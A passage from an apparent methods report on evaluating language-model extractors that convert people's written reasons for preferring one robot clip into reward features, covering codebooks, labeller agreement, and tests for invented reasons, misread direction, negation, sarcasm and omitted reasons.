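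Real participants can ask a chatbot to explain their choice and submit its answer. That answer is likely to be fluent and easy to label, so it could make an extractor look better than it is. It also reveals little about the participant, who may only have clicked a button. Asking the participant to confirm the reading may not expose the problem, because a sensible explanation is easy to agree with.

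Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, screened for this when they asked experts which of two Python programs they preferred. Before collecting written reasons for slight preferences from the final 26 experts, they ran a trial in which four experts each explained two of their earlier choices. The researchers read these explanations and compared them with ones from ChatGPT and Gemini using BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. They also excluded people whose numerical ratings looked mechanical, for example because the same sequence kept recurring.

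A trial with eight answers is too small to show how well this screening works. Mokhova and colleagues give cut-offs for the rating checks but none for BERTScore, and similarity to a chatbot's answer is weak evidence that someone used a chatbot when there are few reasons to give. If one program has far more comments, an honest expert and ChatGPT may both write that it's easier to follow. The corridor has only three features, so honest answers there would resemble a chatbot's even more often.

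Prevention is probably more useful than detection. Wu disabled copying and pasting on the study page, which is easy to do, although a determined participant can still retype an answer. Wu also enforced a minimum length, which seems a poor idea here because people who have run out of reasons will pad the text with passing mentions. PREDILECT let unsure participants leave the box empty, which gives them less reason to make something up, with or without a chatbot.

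### Writing the codebook

The reference labels should come from people who follow a *codebook*, a document that defines each label and when to use it. Published research often neglects this. *Validity and Transparency in Quantifying Open-Ended Data*, a review of 956 articles in four leading psychology journals, found that 21% included open-ended data coded by people. Only about a third of those gave enough detail for others to repeat the coding or judge its validity.

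The hardest part of interpreting written reasons is deciding how much a text implies. A rule that accepts only named features is easy to apply, but it would discard "cut it a bit fine", which doesn't name one. It may also lose information about the person. *Categorizing Topics Versus Inferring Attitudes* (Hobbs and Green, 2024) used surveys that asked the same people the same open-ended questions at different times. A method that infers the attitudes implied by people's words gave more consistent results for each person than hand-coding into narrow categories did. It also did better than language model output. A reading that captures a stable preference should be consistent over time, though consistency doesn't prove that a reading is accurate.

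A workable rule is to require an implied feature when the words have one ordinary meaning in the scene, and to allow but not require it when several features would fit. The codebook then needs two columns of labels, "must report" and "may report". In the invented examples below, the extractor loses marks for omitting a "must report" feature. "May report" features don't affect its score, and any other feature it reports counts as an error.

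| Text | Must report | May report | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The other one drove too fast" | Speed, negative, high | – | The words name the feature |
| "The other one nearly clipped someone" | Distance to human, negative, low | – | The phrase has one ordinary meaning here |
| "It was calmer around the people" | Other: calm behaviour | Speed, positive, low; distance to human, positive, high | Both features fit, and neither is certain |
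| "The one that stopped by the star was smoother" | Other: smoothness | – | The star only identifies the clip |

The "may report" column also prevents false precision. Without it, whoever decides the label for "calmer" has to choose between speed and distance, and the extractor's score depends partly on that guess.

### Labelling the texts and asking the writers

At least two people should label every text independently, after practising on texts that won't be in the final set. Practice usually reveals gaps in the codebook, and it's better to fix them before the real labelling begins. *Please explain your response*, a guide to coding this kind of answer, comes with example materials for practice.

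The labellers should not see the extractor's output, because a plausible wrong label is easy to accept and a missing one is easy to overlook when the rest of the answer looks fine. If people and models tend to make similar mistakes, as He and Schonlau found for older models, a labeller who only checks the output will tend to miss the errors the check is meant to catch.

It also makes sense to give the labellers only what the extractor gets, without the clips. Someone who watches the clips will form their own view of which is better and why, and may read it into the text. This can happen even when they agree with the writer's choice, because people can make the same choice for different reasons. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, had three people judge each of 500 short moral scenarios. They agreed on the verdict 88% of the time. But when they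 thought an everyday action was wrong and picked from ten moral principles to say why, two people's picks overlapped by only 0.42 on average, where 1 means identical picks. In cases about whether an excuse releases someone from a duty, the average was 0.27.

Next, the evaluator calculates how often the labellers agree, before they discuss the disputed texts, since afterwards they will agree on everything. Pew Research Center (2020) did this for six open-ended survey questions and found that its coders agreed on 94% of answers. It excluded blank answers because coding them takes no judgement. Evaluators should also exclude empty text boxes, which would otherwise inflate the agreement rate.

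The labellers then discuss each dispute with the codebook in front of them, and a third person decides if they can't agree. Some disputes will come from slips, which are easy to correct. If both readings still seem defensible after the discussion, they belong under "may report". The original labels should stay on file, because they show which texts are hard.

Finally, the researchers ask a random sample of writers what they meant. The sample should include texts on which the labellers agreed, since two readers can share a misunderstanding. The best time to ask is the end of the session, when writers still remember their choices but the list of features can no longer influence what they write. Each writer sees the pair of clips again with their own text and marks every listed feature as "a reason I meant", "true, but not a reason I meant" or "neither". Writers should also be able to add a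 reason that isn't listed.

Participants should mark the features themselves without seeing anyone else's labels, because this gives stronger evidence than asking them "Did you mean that the robot was slower?" In Wu's experiment, most people accepted a false statement about their own choice, so participants may well accept a false reading of their own sentence.

When the writer and the labellers disagree, the researchers should keep both answers. If the writer says that "calmer" meant distance, the extractor's score should not change, because the text didn't contain that information. But if this happens often, a better extractor won't help much, and the money is better spent on asking a follow-up question, such as "What made it calmer?"

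## Testing for invented and over-attributed reasons

An evaluator with reference labels can count how often an extractor reports a feature that the text doesn't support. Few researchers have published such counts for reasons used in a reward function. PREDILECT, which used GPT-4, still has the most direct check.

### GPT-4 against one human labeller

Holk and colleagues compared GPT-4's triples from the corridor study with the labels of one person who read the same texts.

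| | Feature | Sentiment | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.71% | 77.14% | 80% |
| "False positives" | 11.54% | 13.04% | 8% |

The accuracy figures count omissions as errors, along with everything GPT-4 got wrong. In the second row, "false positive" has two meanings. For features, it means that GPT-4 named something the participant never mentioned, according to the labeller (11.54%). For sentiment and magnitude, it means that GPT-4 and the labeller found the same feature but disagreed about whether the participant liked it (13.04%) or whether its value was high or low (8%). Those disagreements are misreadings, so only the feature figure measures invented reasons.

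It isn't entirely clear what the 11.54% is a percentage of. Holk and colleagues write that GPT-4 makes this error 11.54% of the time "when identifying features", which probably means 11.54% of the features it reported. But statisticians usually define a false positive rate as the share of absent features that a system wrongly reports. Suppose GPT-4 checks 100 texts for three features each, and 180 of the 300 possible features are absent. If it reports 113 features and 13 are invented, the error rate is 11.5% of the reported features but only 7.2% of the absent ones. Publishing the counts would avoid this confusion, but the PREDILECT table gives only percentages.

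The figure probably also mixes invented reasons with over-attributions, because a false goal feature counts the same whether or not the text mentions the star in passing. There was only one labeller, so some of the disagreements may be the labeller's mistakes.

This result dates from 2024, and developers have since replaced the model several times. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with a 2025 or 2026 model. The nearest comparable test comes from *GRACE* (2024), a system that generates socially appropriate robot actions. It used GPT-4o-mini to sort people's explanations of such actions into categories like "human state". One researcher drew up nine main categories from 100 explanations, then labelled another 200 herself. Her labels matched the model's in 95.28% of cases.

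The 95.28% figure may not measure the same thing as PREDILECT's 85.71%. No whole number of texts out of 200 gives 95.28%, but 1,715 out of 1,800 does, so the researcher probably counted each of nine categories in each text as a separate case. A short explanation can't cover all nine, so most of the 1,800 cases were probably easy ones where the category was absent, and a model that reported almost nothing would also have matched her well.

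In a newer robot study, *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026), participants described in their own words how a robot should trade off route length, distance and speed. Two language models turned the descriptions into rules, and the participants themselves rated the rules for relevance. Both models got positive ratings, averaging 6.35 for Mistral-Large-2.1 and 6.08 for GPT-4o. However, someone can find a rule relevant without having asked for it, so these ratings could be high even if the models added rules of their own.

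### Does the robot's goal excuse the errors?

Holk and colleagues attribute most of GPT-4's errors to the task description at the start of their prompt, because the faulty output usually still fitted that description. They report that the error rate falls to low single digits if the description counts as evidence alongside the text. They treat this as support for their hypothesis that GPT-4 extracts the information accurately.

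But this changes what counts as an error, from a reason the participant didn't give to one that doesn't make sense for a robot with this task. "Distance to goal, positive, low" always makes sense, so GPT-4 could return that triple for "It was just better" and still be scored as correct.

The description also fits almost anything GPT-4 might return. It mentions people and a goal, which covers two of the three features. Either preference about speed fits too, because a faster robot reaches the star sooner and a slower one feels safer to the people around it. Holk and colleagues suggest that this conflict explains why GPT-4 misread speed more often than the other features. Only an odd triple, such as one that praises driving close to people, would clash with the description. Most errors would therefore have fitted the goal even if the description hadn't caused them. Running the same texts without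 the description would test whether it did, but Holk and colleagues don't report doing so.

They anticipate part of this objection. They argue that a summary of the goal helps the model make useful inferences about what people leave unsaid, though these won't suit every application. For personalisation, they suggest telling the model to focus on the individual's words and not to infer anything from the goal.

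This has some merit, because the participants were told to judge how well the robot did its job, so many of them probably did care about the star. Sumers and colleagues also showed with their shapes game that a system can learn more by going beyond the literal text.

But an inference that would be the same for every participant gives no information about any particular one. If the designers want the robot to reach the star, they can add that to the reward function themselves and choose its weight. When the extractor adds it instead, its weight depends on how often GPT-4 mentions the goal, and it enters the training data as a reason given by people who may not have had it in mind. The purpose of asking for written reasons is to learn what those people think, so inferences from the goal should be off by default. For the same reason, 11.54% is the better estimate of how often GPT-4 invented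 reasons. The lower figure is for a different, easier task.

### Precision and recall for clear and vague instructions

Unlike PREDILECT, *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) reports precision and recall separately, for a robot arm that carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. Its system learns from demonstrations paired with short instructions, such as "Stay away from the laptop". GPT-4o reads each instruction and returns a relevance mask over 19 *state components*, the numbers that describe the scene. Twelve give the position and rotation of the robot's gripper, and the other seven give the positions of the person, laptop and table.

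A program generated the instructions from known preferences, so the correct mask was also known. The program made vague versions by leaving out either the object, as in "Stay away", or the relation, as in "Table". In a third condition, GPT-5 tried to clarify the vague instruction by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. For example, if the arm had detoured around the table, "Stay away" became "Stay away from the table". GPT-4o then produced a mask from the clarified instruction.

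| Instruction | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.789 | 1.000 | 0.882 |
| Vague | 0.531 | 0.910 | 0.670 |
| Vague, then clarified by GPT-5 | 0.705 | 0.882 | 0.783 |

With clear instructions, GPT-4o found every relevant component, but about a fifth of the components it marked were irrelevant. With vague instructions, nearly half were irrelevant. Its recall stayed high, which suggests that it handled ambiguity by marking extra components. This is the kind of over-attribution in which a vague text merely allows a feature. GPT-4o would score very well on an evaluation that reported only recall, because recall doesn't penalize irrelevant components.

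Clarifying the instructions removed many of the false marks. The paper's caption states that it improved all the metrics, but recall fell from 0.910 to 0.882. The fall is small compared with the variation between the five runs, so it may be chance. Incorrect clarifications are also a plausible cause, since GPT-5 produced a correct one only 76.4% of the time on average. If it picks the wrong object, the mask will probably leave out the right one.

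These figures don't translate directly into rates of invented reasons, because one object corresponds to several state components. For "Stay away from the laptop", an accurate mask marks three coordinates for the gripper and three for the laptop. If GPT-4o also marks the person's three coordinates, that single invented reason lowers precision to 6/9, or 0.67. If it marks three irrelevant rotation components instead, precision falls by the same amount, though no reader would say it had invented a reason. Evaluators should therefore score whole features where they can. The instructions were also commands generated from a few patterns, and people's explanations of their choices vary more.

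### What newer models do when a text is silent

Models have improved since GPT-4o, but some still fill gaps in a text with outside knowledge. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna on short texts about ordinary people. Each text used the name of one of 995 public figures. The prompt told the models to label the person's occupation, age, country and gender using only what the text stated or clearly implied, and to answer that they couldn't determine a label if the text didn't support one. Wang and Song also ran each text with up to four control names, including an unrelated synthetic one, to measure the effect of the famous name alone.

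When a text contradicted the facts about the public figure, for example by describing the person as a plumber in Winnipeg, none of the three models ever chose the remembered answer. When a text gave no relevant information, for example only that the person had joined a choir, GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the public figure's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often than it did with a synthetic name. The difference was 14.9 points for age and 6.8 for country.

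Of these unsupported labels, 98.6% were true of the public figure, so fact-checking would have caught almost none of them. Counting the robot's goal as evidence causes the same problem, because a label can be sensible or even true without coming from the text.

Small changes to the prompt had a large effect on the rate of these errors. Warning the model that annotators with low accuracy would lose their place on the project raised it by 8.7 points, and offering a bonus for every specific answer raised it by 12.4 points. A short reminder that the person might only share a name with someone famous eliminated the errors, as did replacing the name with a placeholder, but both made the gender labels somewhat worse.

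The 17-point figure doesn't apply to the corridor, since a model has no memorized information about an anonymous participant. The difference between contradicting a goal and not mentioning it probably does apply. An extractor may handle "I didn't care whether it reached the star" correctly and still add the goal to a text that never mentions it, so a test set needs plenty of texts that don't mention the goal. The results also suggest that a prompt shouldn't make "none" sound like a failure. A specific reminder, such as "The robot's task is background information and not something the participant wrote", may work better than a general request to be accurate.

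### Stray words and surplus labels

The most relevant evidence on over-attribution comes from research on search engines. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025) had nine models from 2023 and 2024 judge whether passages were relevant to a search query. Trained human judges had already rated the same 4,222 passages and found 33% relevant. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 labelled 53% as relevant and Cohere's Command-R+ labelled 84%. GPT-4o was close to the human rate at 32%.

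The human judges agreed with GPT-4 on 92% of the passages it labeled irrelevant, but on only 56% of those it labeled relevant. Yet its overall agreement with them was about as high as agreement between people in earlier studies. An extractor can similarly agree well with annotators overall even if many of the features it reports are wrong.

The false positives tended to contain words from the query. Passages that GPT-4 wrongly called relevant contained 80% of the query words on average, compared with 69% for passages it correctly rejected. Alaofi and colleagues then inserted query words into random and irrelevant passages, and found that the models were "highly influenced" by these words.

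Asking for an explanation along with the label had mixed effects. It reduced the share of passages that GPT-4 labeled relevant from 53% to 31% and raised its precision from 0.56 to 0.68. For GPT-4o, the share rose from 32% to 38% and precision fell from 0.69 to 0.65. Designers can't assume that an extractor will over-attribute less if it is asked for an explanation.

An extractor has to make a similar decision. When a word such as "star" matches its list, it has to determine whether the person meant the word as a reason. However, a written reason is much shorter than a web passage, and a feature isn't a search query. These models are also old, so the percentages shouldn't be used to predict how a current model will behave, but the insertion test is easy to repeat.

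Coding survey answers is closer to coding written reasons, because coders often assign several codes to a short answer. There is little evidence on whether models assign too many. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025), a study of German survey answers, notes that research on how well language models code open-ended answers is scarce. In *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (2026), which compares GPT-5 with human coders, one coder complained that the model overinterpreted short and unclear answers. That coder would still have been comfortable using it for the remaining analysis, and others found its coding in line with their own.

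In *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026), three recent models from different companies coded 756 student answers. Some questions allowed more than one code. All three models chose the same set of codes for 445 answers, or 58.9%. In the other 41.1%, at least one model must have added, dropped or swapped a code, but we can't tell which of these happened from the counts alone, without human labels for comparison.

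In their emotion study, Li and colleagues found that language models can assign more labels without assigning too many. Finding out whether a particular extractor reports too much requires testing it on texts like the ones it will read.

### Tests in which the right answer is known

An evaluator can build several such tests with little effort, because after changing a text or prompt in a controlled way, they know whether and how the output should change.

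The evaluator collects texts that give no reason involving a listed feature, such as bare judgements ("It was just better"), typed non-answers ("NA"), comments about the task ("Hard to choose") and reasons that aren't on the list ("The video was sharper"). Any listed feature the extractor outputs for these texts is an invented reason. Real studies supply many such texts. The team in the engineering study kept answers such as "NA" and coded them "Uncodable", which is better than deleting them because the extractor can still be tested on them.

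PREDILECT's prompt looks prone to failing this test, because it asks which features mattered most, which implies that at least one did, and it includes no statement that the answer can be empty.

In a **swapped-description test**, the evaluator runs the same texts twice and changes only the robot's task, for example from reaching the star to keeping people company. The features should stay the same because the participants' texts do. If goal features disappear and distance to human replaces them, both came from the description. This test would settle whether Holk and colleagues' explanation is right. Some outputs change between runs even with the same prompt, so the evaluator should also run the original prompt twice to measure how much they vary by chance.

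**Features mentioned in passing.** The evaluator adds a phrase such as "on its way to the star" to texts that don't give the goal as a reason. The phrase should read naturally, since participants don't write loose keywords. Wang and Song wrote similar passing mentions for a test in which models assessed job applicants, including one who had "once met" a public figure at an airport. Two annotators should confirm that the added phrase isn't a reason, because "it got to the star" could easily be one. The evaluator also tries a neutral phrase of similar length, such as "in the second half of the clip", to check whether any extra words would have the same effect.

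**Removing the supporting words.** If the extractor reports speed for "It kept its distance and moved at a slower pace", the evaluator deletes "and moved at a slower pace" and runs the extractor again. If it still reports speed, the feature didn't depend on those words. This test works on real texts without reference labels. It also complements the quotation rule, because a model can find a quotation to support a feature it would have reported anyway.

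*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-way version of this idea to explain why a reward model scores one chatbot response higher than another. A language model proposes a behaviour that might account for the difference. The test then adds that behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower it. GPT-4o's proposals passed both parts in only 35% to 38% of cases, depending on the reward model. Explaining a reward model's scores is harder than reading a sentence, so an extractor should do much better, but the result shows that plausible reasons often fail when tested.

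### Asking a second model to check

These tests measure how often an extractor invents reasons, but they don't identify the invented ones in new data. A second language model can try to do that by taking a participant's text and one reported feature, and classifying whether the text gives that feature as a reason. Its prompt should leave out the task description, or the model may accept the same inferences from the goal that misled the extractor.

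Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, measured how well such a judge works on a related task. Language models had written rationales for why an image was or wasn't persuasive, and GPT-6 Astra judged whether the image supported each one. The researchers compared its judgments with the majority vote of three people who judged the same 300 rationales.

| | People accepted | People rejected |
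|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra accepted | 238 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra rejected | 33 | 20 |

People accepted 238 of the 247 rationales that the judge accepted, or 96.4%. That is only slightly better than the 90.3% that a judge approving everything would have scored, since people accepted 271 of all 300. The right column is more important. Of the 29 rationales that people rejected, the judge rejected 20 and accepted 9, or 31%. It also rejected 33 that people accepted, so most of its 53 rejections were wrong by their standard.

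An earlier version of the judge, based on GPT-5, had done much worse, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.145 against the human majority (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Lee and colleagues found that it accepted unsupported inferences, such as calling people "security personnel" when the image only showed them wearing identification badges. They wrote clearer guidelines, added five examples and switched to GPT-6 Astra, and kappa rose to 0.418. One new guideline is that the presence of a named object isn't enough. The equivalent for the corridor would be that mentioning the star isn't enough to make the goal a reason.

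Checking a sentence should be easier than checking an interpretation of an image. When Lee and colleagues had GPT-5 judge from the text alone whether a rationale supported its verdict, kappa was 0.992. But those rationales openly supported one of two verdicts, while a participant's remark may only hint at a feature, so a checker's accuracy on written reasons has to be measured separately.

The simplest way to test the checker is to plant errors. The evaluator pairs some texts with features taken from other participants' texts, has a person confirm that the features don't fit, and counts how many the checker rejects. It also helps to use a checker and an extractor from different developers, although even unrelated models can make the same mistakes.

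### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator has 100 corridor texts, and two annotators have judged that none of them gives the goal or distance to people as a reason. Sixty are only about speed ("It went slower") and 40 contain no reason. The table shows in how many of the 100 texts the extractor reports each of the two absent features. All the numbers are invented.

| Run | Distance to goal | Distance to human |
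|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, with the task of reaching the star | 14 | 5 |
| Same prompt again | 13 | 6 |
| Task swapped for keeping people company | 4 | 15 |
| Task removed | 4 | 5 |
| Task removed, "on its way to the star" added to the 60 speed texts | 16 | 5 |
| Task removed, neutral phrase added to the 60 speed texts | 5 | 5 |

The original prompt produces 14 invented goals. Running it again changes the total by only one, but removing the task description reduces it to 4, so about 10 of the 14 came from that description. Swapping in a task about people confirms this, because distance to human rises from 5 to 15. Adding the passing mention of the star produces 11 more goals than adding the neutral phrase. The extractor therefore over-attributes the goal in about 18% of the 60 texts that mention the star in passing, and removing the task description doesn't prevent this.

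The evaluator can also compare possible remedies. Suppose the extractor correctly reports speed in 57 of the 60 speed texts, whether or not the prompt includes the task, and never reports it for the other 40. With the original prompt, it returns 57 correct features and 19 false ones. Suppose also that a second model has the same error rates as Lee and colleagues' judge, catching 69% of the false features and wrongly rejecting 12% of the correct ones.

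| Remedy | Correct features kept | False features kept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 19 | 75% | 95% |
| Second model | 50 | 6 | 89% | 83% |
| Task removed from the prompt | 57 | 9 | 86% | 95% |
| Both | 50 | 3 | 94% | 83% |

Removing the task achieves nearly the same precision as adding the second model, loses no correct features, and requires no extra computation. The second model is worth adding only if a false reason does more harm than a missing one. That is probably true in PREDILECT. With Peng and colleagues' masks, however, omissions can create false data, so losing seven correct features might cancel out the benefit.

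These percentages apply only to this test set, which deliberately includes many texts with no real reasons to find. A larger share of ordinary texts would contain real reasons, so precision would probably be higher. The 75% is therefore not comparable with PREDILECT's results.

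## Testing for misread direction, level and indirect wording

An extractor can identify the right features but get their direction wrong, which can train the robot to do the opposite of what people want. The tests for invented reasons don't catch this error. Checking the direction takes care, because two outputs that look different can express the same preference.

### Two labels for the same preference

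Holk and colleagues published two readings of "moved at a slower pace", (speed, positive, low) and (speed, negative, high). Both favour a slower robot, but an evaluator who takes the first as the reference and compares them slot by slot will find two errors in the second.

A simple calculation avoids this. Count "positive" and "high" as +1, and "negative" and "low" as −1. The product of sentiment and magnitude is then the sign of the reward weight:

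- positive, low: (+1) × (−1) = −1
- negative, high: (−1) × (+1) = −1

The signs match, but the two outputs still train PREDILECT's reward model on different stretches of the preferred clip.

| Output for speed | Favours | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, low | Slower | Slowest stretch counts as good |
| Negative, high | Slower | Fastest stretch counts as bad |
| Positive, high | Faster | Fastest stretch counts as good |
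| Negative, low | Faster | Slowest stretch counts as bad |

Suppose the robot in the preferred clip drives at 1.2 metres per second along an empty part of the corridor and slows to 0.4 when it reaches the people. The output "positive, low" raises the reward for driving slowly beside people, which is presumably what the participant liked, whereas "negative, high" lowers the reward for the empty part, where the speed bothered nobody. PREDILECT's reward function is a neural network that takes the robot's whole state as input, so the second output could lead the robot to avoid empty corridors. If the reward were a weighted sum and the system used only the sign, the two outputs would have the same effect.

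Evaluators should report separate scores for exact labels and for direction, because disagreements about sentiment and magnitude cancel out when they affect the same feature. Holk and colleagues report only the two label disagreements separately, at roughly 13% of shared features for sentiment and 8% for magnitude. The share of reversed directions could therefore be anywhere from about 5%, if every magnitude disagreement coincided with a sentiment disagreement, to about 21%, if none did.

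GPT-4's second reading may be about the other robot, because "slower" implies that the other robot was faster, and "negative, high" fairly describes that robot. PREDILECT applies the label to the preferred clip regardless. An extractor avoids this mix-up if it also reports which clip the label describes.

The direction can also go wrong after extraction. The training loss in the PREDILECT paper adds the predicted reward of good stretches and subtracts that of bad ones. With positive coefficients, minimising this loss would lower the reward for good stretches, the reverse of what Holk and colleagues describe. This is probably a notation error, but anyone reimplementing the method should feed in one hand-made triple and check which way the reward moves.

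### Why speed caused the most trouble

Holk and colleagues blame GPT-4's frequent misreadings of speed on the conflict between reaching the star and making people feel safe. But GPT-4 may have read all three features equally poorly, with the problem showing only for speed. Nearly everyone wants the robot to keep away from people and get to the star, so a model that ignored the wording and returned the usual preference would rarely be wrong about either distance. Participants differed about speed, and one chose a video "because of the fast speed". Good results for distance are therefore weak evidence that a model has read the direction from the text.

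To separate the two explanations, an evaluator can write texts that express unusual preferences about distance, such as "I liked that it came right up to people, it seemed friendlier". The correct output for this example is "distance to human, positive, low". If the extractor often returns "high" for such texts, it is relying on what people usually want. If it labels them correctly and its errors on speed disappear when the task description is removed from the prompt, Holk and colleagues' explanation is probably right.

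Even when a model gets the direction right, it can lose part of what the person meant. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026), ten adults with partial or complete paralysis watched videos of a robot fetching things in a kitchen and commented freely, in 4 to 226 words. Shankar and colleagues point out that one person may want a slower robot because of a physical limitation and another because they need to feel safe. They also describe a user who likes fast robots and silent robots but is startled by a robot that is both, so no single weight on speed can represent that user's preferences.

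Their system therefore has Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, write a default setting with exceptions, such as a medium distance in general and a larger one when the robot approaches the user's side. PREDILECT's triples cannot record exceptions. "Too fast near the people" and "too fast" both become the triple "speed, negative, high", so the robot may move very slowly even in an empty corridor. Until the format can record conditions, evaluators should at least count how many texts contain one.

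### Wording that names no feature

The QuickLAP user study gives some idea of what happens when people don't talk in terms of features. Fifteen non-experts spoke while correcting a simulated car with a steering wheel. Each tried three versions of the system, which learned from steering alone, from words alone or from both. Before each attempt, they watched the driving style they were supposed to teach. Abi Nader and colleagues found that the version using both learned the reward weights with less error than the version using words alone (p = .015) or steering alone (p = .040).

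This result differs from the simulations, where words alone had done just as well. On the four-lane road, the average error was 0.202 with words alone and 0.206 with both. For the robot arm, it was 0.043 and 0.044. Abi Nader and colleagues attribute the change to the wording. Their simulated phrases, such as "Avoid the obstacle", corresponded directly to a feature, but the non-experts often used indirect ones, such as "move to the right lane".

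A phrase about changing lanes can mislead an extractor that matches words. QuickLAP has a feature with "lane" in its name, but it measures how well the car stays in the centre of its lane. Someone who wants to change lanes more likely cares about a cone or puddle in the lane they are leaving.

The study measured the learned weights, not GPT-4o's readings, so it doesn't show how often GPT-4o made such errors. In the words-only version, GPT-4o still received information on how the steering had changed each feature. That version was at a disadvantage because its learning rule could not fall back on the steering when GPT-4o was unsure. In the full method, with the settings Abi Nader and colleagues use to illustrate the rule, a confidence of 0.9 gives the words about 99% of the influence and the steering the rest, while a confidence of 0.2 gives the words only 6%.

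A written reason comes only with a choice between two clips, which provides much less information than steering does. Even so, a program can check the choice against the text. One driver in the study told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while steering towards it, and the corridor data can be searched for similar contradictions. If the extractor's output favours a slower robot, the preferred robot should be the slower of the two. If it was the faster one, the extractor may have misread the text, the participant may have misjudged the speeds, or the text may mention slowness as a drawback. The program can't distinguish these cases, but it can select texts for a person to read without needing reference labels. The measurements also stay out of the extractor's prompt.

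People find indirect wording difficult as well. *From Annotation to Adaptation* (2025), a study of how language models extract opinions about particular aspects of a product or service, says that human annotators find identifying implied aspects slow and demanding. Models can read a sentence too literally or read too much into it. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) tested models from Llama to GPT-5.2 on whether a sentence argued for or against something. In 2,030 errors, the models took a factual statement literally and labelled it neutral, and in about 1,146 they added context that is common in public debate but absent from the text.

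In the corridor example, a person might write "The other one passed ten centimetres from a woman". This states a fact without any word of judgement, but it is plainly a complaint about distance. Telling the extractor to infer implied complaints would help with this text but would probably produce more invented reasons elsewhere, so an evaluator should rerun the tests for invented reasons after any such change.

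### Negation

Current models still have trouble with "not", at least in questions. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) gave eight models pairs of questions that differed only in a negation, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model answered the first question correctly, it repeated that answer to the second in 37.4% to 71.1% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was 39.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

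An extractor based on one of these models will almost certainly do better on written reasons than the models do on questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?" People rarely ask such questions, and the model has to come up with an alternative to answer them. A written reason such as "It wasn't too fast" is ordinary English, and the extractor only has to choose between two directions.

The models repeated the original answer more often when they had been more confident in it. An extractor could have similar trouble when a negation contradicts a strong expectation, as in "I didn't want it to keep so far away from me". A test set of only sensible wishes would miss this problem.

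Models' accuracy also differs dramatically between a negative prefix and the word "not", even when the content is identical, according to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026). A test should therefore include both "It was unhurried" and "It was not hurried". Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *How Language Models Process Negation* that open-weight models often answer negated questions wrongly even though some of their internal components process the negation correctly, because shortcuts in the later layers override those components. A model that handles one phrasing may therefore fail on another, and it makes sense to test the extractor with the full prompt it will use in practice.

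Sentences with several negations are harder still. In the study of argument classification, the model misread a long sentence about the death penalty that ends by denying that certain murder rates are "evidence of the failure of deterrence". It missed the final "not" and took the sentence to mean the opposite. Participants rarely write sentences like that about a robot, but when typing quickly they do write things like "I didn't dislike the one that wasn't slow".

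### Hedges, faint praise and irony

There is much less evidence on softer wording, and none of it comes from explanations of a preference. For *T-FIX* (2025), experts reviewed how a language model rated cues of politeness. They mostly agreed with it about explicit cues such as "please" and "thank you", but found that it gave too much weight to "I think" and "maybe". An extractor would make an equivalent mistake if it treated "I think it was maybe a bit fast" as mild approval. The participant may be unsure or simply polite, but is still complaining about the speed.

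Faint praise is hard to interpret because the same words can express satisfaction or disappointment. *Reasoning Beyond Labels* (2025), a study of sentiment in WhatsApp messages, gives the example of "sawa tu", Swahili for "just okay", which can also convey resignation or frustration. In the corridor study, one participant explained a choice with "Did not hit a human", and GPT-4 returned the feature "distance to human" with a positive direction and a high level. The direction is right, but the level is doubtful because a robot can avoid hitting someone by a few centimetres. The search routine then rewards the moment when the robot was furthest from everybody, which may have nothing to do with avoiding a collision.

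*Sarc7* (2025) compares a step-by-step reasoning prompt with an emotion-focused prompt on seven types of sarcasm. People writing in a feedback box seem most likely to use polite sarcasm, such as "How thoughtful of it to leave me a whole centimetre".

| Correctly identified | Step-by-step prompt | Emotion prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite sarcasm | 10.34% | 33.33% | 57.30% |
| Sincere remarks | 91.17% | 66.38% | 95.04% |

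The emotion prompt recognised more of the polite sarcasm but also mistook a third of the sincere remarks for sarcasm. If 3 of 100 corridor texts are sarcastic, it would flag about 33 of the 97 sincere ones. Automatically reversing the direction of every flagged text would therefore do far more harm than the sarcasm. These results date from 2025 and newer models may well do better, though *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), a survey, concludes that larger models don't automatically understand sarcasm. For now, comparing the output with the measured speeds and distances is a safer way to find sarcastic texts. A participant who sarcastically praises a robot's generous distance will usually have picked the other clip, where the robot kept further away from people.

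### Reasons that go missing

An extractor can also miss a reason. This is most likely when a text gives several reasons, especially a mix of favourable and unfavourable ones. Such mixed feedback is far more common than pure praise or criticism, according to *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025). *A Retail-Corpus for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models* (2025) cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which language models judged the overall tone of a text well but struggled to assign opinions to separate aspects.

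A test for this needs no new labels. The evaluator takes two texts with one reason each, which the extractor reads correctly, and joins them:

- "It was slower" → speed, positive, low
- "It stayed away from people" → distance to human, positive, high
- "It was slower and stayed away from people" → both

If either feature is missing from the third output, combining the reasons caused the omission. Changing the order shows whether the extractor favours the first reason, and adding a third reason shows whether it stops after two. PREDILECT prompts the model for the most important features, which could also lead it to drop a minor reason.

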